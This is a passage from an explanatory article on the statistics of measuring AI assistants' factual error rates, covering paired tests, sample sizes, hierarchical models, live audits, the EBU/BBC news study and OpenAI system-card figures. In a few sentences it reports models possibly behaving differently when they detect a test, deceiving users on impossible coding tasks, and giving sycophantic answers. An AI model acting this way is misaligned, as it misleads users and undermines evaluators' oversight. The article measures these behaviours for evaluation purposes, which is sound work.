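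Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers doesn't solve this either. In Miller's example of true/false questions, doing so triples the part of the variance that repeating questions can't remove, because the model always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Giving two models the same questions usually makes a comparison between them more precise. Suppose the old version of an assistant gets 30 of 500 short questions wrong, and the new version gets 20 of the same questions wrong.

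| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 466 | 4 |
| **Old version wrong** | 14 | 16 |

The two versions had the same result on 482 questions, so only the other 18 can show which is better. The new version did better on 14 of them and the old version on 4. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about 3% of the time. The improvement is 2 points, and the margin for the paired difference is 1.7 points, so the whole range is above zero. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the margin is 2.7 points and the improvement could easily be chance.

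Pairing helps when both models tend to do poorly on the same questions, as Miller expects. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for evaluators, also prefers paired comparisons and reports intervals for the differences. Readers can't make a paired comparison from two published averages, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

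Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired test:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the first bracket is set to give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. ω² measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. σ²_A and σ²_B measure how much each model's results vary between runs of the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per question.

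With ω² at 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. This applies when the evaluator can see the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the evaluator runs each question once and marks it right or wrong, the requirement rises to about 3,900, using Miller's figure of 1/6 per model for the variation between runs. The number can be much lower when both models are usually right. With the same amount of disagreement between the versions, the comparison above would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement.

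### False findings across many uses

Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false finding when there is no real difference. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five comparisons, one for each of the assistant's uses, it is 23%. So if a developer tests a new version on many uses and announces the one that improved, that improvement may be due to chance.

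The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With five uses, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, so the 14-to-4 split would no longer qualify. The stricter threshold also makes real improvements harder to detect, so an evaluator who cares mainly about one use can name it before the test and keep the full 5% for that comparison.

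A company that releases an assistant only if every use is shown to meet its limit doesn't need this correction. An assistant that doesn't meet the limit for one use can be released only if it passes that use's test by chance, and adding requirements for other uses can't make that more likely.

### Dividing the budget

The evaluator tested 1,360 items in all and could have divided them differently. If the only aim is to estimate the overall rate precisely, statisticians give each use a number of items proportional to

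w × √(p(1 − p))

so that a use gets more items if it has more traffic or less predictable results. Taking the observed error rates as true, this leaves medication with no items at all, because its observed rate is zero and the formula treats its results as perfectly predictable.

| Division | Short questions | Documents | Captions | Tool tasks | Medication | Margin of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
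| The original test | 500 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 60 | ±1.4 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 539 | 290 | 304 | 227 | 0 | ±1.3 points |
| A minimum for every use | 260 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 300 | ±1.6 points |

If the evaluator assumes a medication error rate of 1% instead of zero, medication still gets only about 28 items because it has so little traffic. The allocation depends more on what the evaluator wants to estimate than on the assumed rate. To estimate the expected harm per request, the evaluator has to multiply each use's share by the harm its errors cause, which gives medication about 544 of the 1,360 items.

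In the last row, each use first gets enough items to show whether it meets its own limit, and any left over can go wherever they reduce the overall margin most. Compared with the original test, this moves 240 items from short questions to medication. If the error rates stayed the same, the other four verdicts wouldn't change, and the overall margin would grow by only about 0.2 points. The company could then show that medication meets its limit, provided that none of the 300 answers was wrong. With a true error rate of 0.1%, that would happen about 74% of the time.

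Some items also cost more than others, as a pharmacist's judgement costs more than a program's check of a calendar. The evaluator can allow for this by dividing each use's number in the formula by the square root of its cost per item. A use whose items cost four times as much would then get half as many as an otherwise identical use. This adjustment should apply only to the items left after each use has its minimum, or the most dangerous use could lose items because experts are expensive.

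*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes sampling until each interval is as narrow as the evaluator decided in advance, instead of using a fixed division. This works well when the error rates are unknown. The stopping rule has to depend on the interval's width, because stopping as soon as the assistant meets its limit would favour lucky results. It also can't use the usual formula for the width, which gives zero after a single correct answer.

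Software often sets a minimum number of items. The package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15. But even 15 answers without an error would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%.

### Borrowing information between uses

When a use has only a few test items, results from other uses can help estimate its error rate. A *hierarchical model* does this by estimating how much error rates vary between uses, then pulling each use's rate towards the average across uses, most strongly for uses with few items. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

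In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software for this from the UK AI Security Institute. They designed it partly for tests of agents, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results. They call Miller's error bars a useful start but argue that his methods need more data than such tests provide. They also argue that flat models, which ignore the links between groups of questions, produce overconfident conclusions.

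Luettgau and colleagues' first example shows little benefit from the hierarchical model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The usual formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, almost the same as the hierarchical model's. Luettgau and colleagues say the conventional error bars are much narrower than theirs, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. They also object, correctly, that a paired test would need equal numbers of coding and reasoning questions, but different questions aren't pairs, and the ordinary unpaired comparison works with unequal numbers.

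The model's overall score for Claude is midway between its scores on the two kinds of task, so it has the same drawback as a plain average. A company whose requests are 90% reasoning tasks should expect about 80% of answers to be right, well above the midpoint.

A hierarchical model helps most when a use has few test items, but that is also when it is most likely to hide a high error rate. Suppose an AI model has ten uses, and nine of them have error rates near 8%. On the tenth, it gets 6 of 20 items wrong, or 30%. If the hierarchical model gives the other uses as much weight as 50 extra items with 8% wrong, its estimate for the tenth use is (6 + 4)/(20 + 50), or 14%, so the use appears to meet a limit of 20%. This lower estimate is reasonable if the ten uses are alike and the six errors were partly bad luck, but it misses a real problem if the tenth use is different. With 60 wrong out of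 200, the estimate would be 26%, which is over the limit, because the 50 extra items would count for less.

Assumptions about how much uses differ can matter a lot here. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues started by assuming that scores in different domains would differ by only a few percentage points. The actual gap was 37 points. Thousands of results were enough to override the assumption, but twenty might not have been.

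They also say that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything at once. This is partly right. When no use really differs, the results vary about as much as expected by chance, so the model pulls its estimates close together and false findings become rare. But if a few uses do differ, the model allows for larger differences everywhere and pulls the other estimates together much less, so some of the false findings can return.

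Their rule for showing that two models perform equally well is harder to defend. It counts them as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. Suppose one model gets 60 of 1,000 items wrong, with an interval of about 5% to 8%, and another gets 2 of 20 wrong, with an interval of about 3% to 30%. The first interval lies inside the second, but only because the second test was small. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should decide how large a difference would matter and check that the interval for the difference between the models includes no difference that large.

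NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares simple averages with mixed models, a family that includes hierarchical models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It reports that mixed models can measure uncertainty more efficiently and also estimate how difficult each question is. Estimating difficulty is easier when 22 language models answer the same questions, because an evaluator who runs one assistant once can't tell a hard question from an unlucky answer.

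For a release decision, the evaluator should therefore compare each use's own interval with the limit for that use, and report any pooled estimate alongside. This matters most for medication, where a hierarchical model could narrow the interval by borrowing from the 500 short questions, even though accuracy on capital cities is poor evidence of accuracy on doses.

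## Measuring errors after release

A test estimates how often one version of the assistant is wrong on requests like those in the test. After release, both the requests and the assistant can change.

The mix of requests can shift even within one use. Suppose 90% of the short factual questions people ask the assistant are about settled facts, which it gets wrong 4% of the time, and 10% are about current news, which it gets wrong 24% of the time. The overall error rate is 6%, as in the test. If an election raises the share of news questions to 30%, the overall rate rises to 10%, the company's limit for this use, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

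Products also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that decides which model answers each ChatGPT request and keeps learning from what users do, so the same question may go to a different model a month later. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an updated one. The settings used in a test matter too. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. A test at the highest setting would measure a version of the assistant that few people use.

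People also ask follow-up questions, which are the most common use of chatbots for news, at 42%, according to a 2026 Reuters Institute survey summarised in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. A test made up of single questions misses mistakes that carry over from one answer to the next, as Fan and colleagues found with HalluHard.

A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic as looking like an evaluation, compared with almost all of the programming problems in SWE-bench. This is a reason to check whether it makes fewer factual errors when it detects a test, though these figures don't show that it does.

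### Auditing live requests

To find the current error rate, the evaluator draws a random sample of recent requests from each use, as in the original test. The sample should cover the whole period, since people may ask different things at weekends. The evaluator also needs the earlier turns of each conversation and whatever the assistant had to work from, such as the document, the image or the tool records, because graders can't tell whether the answer was right without them.

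Next, the evaluator removes personal data, which can create apparent errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that fabricated facts seemed to become more common in realistic conversations, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal data caused false alarms. For example, if software replaces a name in the request but not in the answer, the name in the answer looks invented. Using the same replacement name throughout the conversation avoids this. Family photographs are harder to anonymize because hiding the people may also hide what the caption describes. The company may therefore need users' permission to show graders the original photographs.

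The graders should follow the same written rules as in the test and judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Mixing in some old test outputs, without telling the graders which they are, shows whether the graders have become stricter or more lenient.

Suppose an audit of 400 short answers finds 24 wrong, or 6%, the same rate as in the test of 500. The margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about 3 points, so the audit has found no sign of a change but can't rule out a modest one.

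The evaluator should also keep a fixed set of requests and rerun it after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools. A monthly rerun would catch changes that a supplier doesn't announce. Because the requests stay the same, the evaluator can compare versions item by item, which helps explain any change in the error rate in live use.

| | Live error rate steady | Live error rate higher |
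|---|---|---|
| **Fixed set steady** | No sign of a problem | The requests have probably changed |
| **Fixed set worse** | The update may have harmed requests that are now rare | The update is probably to blame |

Someone has to update the fixed set's answers when the facts change, and developers must not tune the assistant on it. The set also can't replace the audit, because it doesn't include questions that users have only recently started to ask.

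### Why complaints are no substitute

Suppose those 400 answers came from a month in which the assistant answered 10,000 short factual questions and users reported 30 errors. An error rate of 6% implies about 600 wrong answers. Even if every report was justified, users reported only about 5% of the errors, and a company that relied on complaints would estimate the error rate at 0.3%.

The figure of 600 wrong answers is an estimate. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 400 is 4.1% to 8.8%, or roughly 410 to 880 wrong answers, so users reported somewhere between 3% and 7% of the errors.

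Multiplying complaints by 20 wouldn't solve the problem, because the share of errors that users report can change. If the company makes the report button easier to find, complaints may double while the error rate stays the same. The share also differs between uses. Users will find out if a meeting was moved to the wrong day, but they may never reread a lease and discover that its summary was wrong. If 20% of tool tasks fail and users report 30% of those failures, 10,000 tasks would produce 600 complaints. If 3% of document answers are wrong and users report 3% of those errors, 10,000 answers would produce 9. Tool tasks would draw about 67 times as many complaints, although their error rate is less than seven times as high.

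Users rarely check chatbots' sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder gives these as shares of all respondents, many of whom may hardly use chatbots, so the chatbot figure could be higher among regular users.

Complaints are still useful for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to test. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a reasoning model reads users' responses to detect and diagnose faults. An evaluator could add such faults to the fixed set, then use a random audit to find out how common they are.

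### News questions: the EBU and BBC study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, is probably the largest outside check of assistants on realistic questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

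They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. The next table shows the main kinds of issue, with the last two columns calculated from the study's counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
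| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

The 45% includes answers with sourcing issues, so it is not a rate of false answers. A sourcing issue could be a claim that the cited page doesn't support or a true answer with no source. Gemini had by far the most sourcing issues and the fewest significant factual ones. The accuracy column leaves out misquotations. With those included, the overall figure is 20%, and all four assistants are between 18% and 22%.

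The error rate here also depends on how serious an inaccuracy must be to count. Journalists marked an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader and found minor inaccuracies in another 31% of the answers.

Many of the errors came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, counting the extra questions some broadcasters added.

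The rate depends heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The organisers started with popular search queries and chose the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. These aren't a random sample of what people ask assistants, though the organisers didn't choose them to cause errors. Using only 30 questions also makes the study less informative than its total number of answers suggests. With about 90 answers per question, a correlation of only 0.05 between answers to the same question would leave about as much information as 500 independent answers.

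Other design choices could have raised or lowered the rate. Each prompt included a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have encouraged false attributions. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants had better sources than usual. Because the questions needed so many translations, they were chosen early and left out some fast-moving stories. Each question started a new conversation, so the study didn't test follow-ups. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, although hiding the assistants' names prevented them from favouring one of the four over another.

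The products changed quickly. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test and on GPT-5 by the time the report appeared. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which gives some idea of the trend. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The fall in accuracy issues could be due to chance, even if every answer is treated as independent. The two tests also used different questions, and the first used paid versions of some assistants.

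In January 2026, a Polish readership research organisation, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa (PBC), presented a repeat of the study. Markowska (2026), who works for PBC, writes in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that its results were close to those from other countries. The EBU (2025) had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

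### What developers have published

Developers can see conversations that outsiders can't. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran several models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used a model with web access to check their responses for factual errors. According to Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 card includes a similar test.

| Card | Model | Claims wrong | Responses with a major error |
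|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears on both cards, but from one to the next its error rate per claim fell by three quarters while its error rate per response rose by half. The prompts, the grader, the definition of an error or perhaps the model itself must have changed, so only figures from the same card are comparable. OpenAI now warns that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable.

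The grader is another weak point. People who checked the claims it had extracted agreed with it 75% of the time, and OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader tended to be right more often. But raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare, and the 75% figure alone isn't enough information to correct the published rates for the grader's mistakes.

The newer cards don't report a comparable rate for ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, which it says aren't representative of traffic. It describes individual claims as 23% more likely to be correct, which probably means they were 23% less likely to be wrong. Responses had an error only 3% less often, because they contained more claims. The test may slightly favour the new model, as the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5*, and so may the similar test for GPT-6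 Astra.

The improvement a developer reports can depend on the prompts used. Claimer's *Public evidence library* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, but 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations.

These are all OpenAI's own figures, and no outsider seems to have checked the ones from ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. It suggests that outsiders replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and reports that this predicts real failure rates surprisingly well. That could help, although OpenAI had to use its private data to check those predictions.

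In the EBU study, journalists found significant factual inaccuracies in 20% of ChatGPT's answers when it ran on GPT-4o. Similarly, OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses. The figures are probably this close partly by chance, since the EBU's covers news questions and OpenAI's covers everything people ask ChatGPT.

### How well tests predicted errors in use

The GPT-5 card also has pairs of results from tests and from real or realistic conversations. The first three rows compare gpt-5-thinking with o3, and the last compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o.

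| Test | Change in the test | Change in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions (SimpleQA, no web access) | Wrong answers down 13% | Responses with a major error down 78% |
| Long answers (LongFact and FActScore) | Wrong claims down more than 80% | Wrong claims down 65% |
| Deception in impossible coding tasks | Down 64% | Deception down 56% |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Down 64% | Down 69% for free users, 75% for paying ones |

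Every test showed the correct direction of change, but SimpleQA greatly understated the improvement, probably in part because ChatGPT can search the web. The tests were also poor measures of how common a problem is. The coding test found deception in 17% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, while a monitor flagged about 2.1% of its responses in realistic conversations. Only the sycophancy row uses live traffic; for the other rows, OpenAI ran the models on realistic conversations.

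OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts of how often a model will misbehave with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers had the new model write the next reply in past conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including banned content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before seeing any data from real use.

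When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. But assuming that the new model would behave like the old one was a strong baseline. The simulation came closer than this baseline to the true rate in 8 of 11 cases with large changes, which could easily be luck, and The Daily Pac reports more mixed results across all categories.

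An evaluator can check such a simulation by replaying the old conversations with the old model as well. The error rate in the replay should match the rate in that model's real answers. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the rates sometimes differed significantly, so the forecasts for GPT-5.5 may be biased too.

Accurate forecasts of how often a model produces banned content don't guarantee accurate forecasts of how often it gets dates or captions wrong. For factual errors, there seems to be no published case in which a developer recorded a predicted rate before release and then audited the same model's live answers. The assistant's company could do this with little work by recording its expected error rate for each use before release and auditing live answers a month later. The audit would be most useful for medication questions. If users ask 10,000 short factual questions in a month,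 roughly 1,250 should be about medication, more than enough to draw the sample of 299 that the company needs to test its 1% limit.
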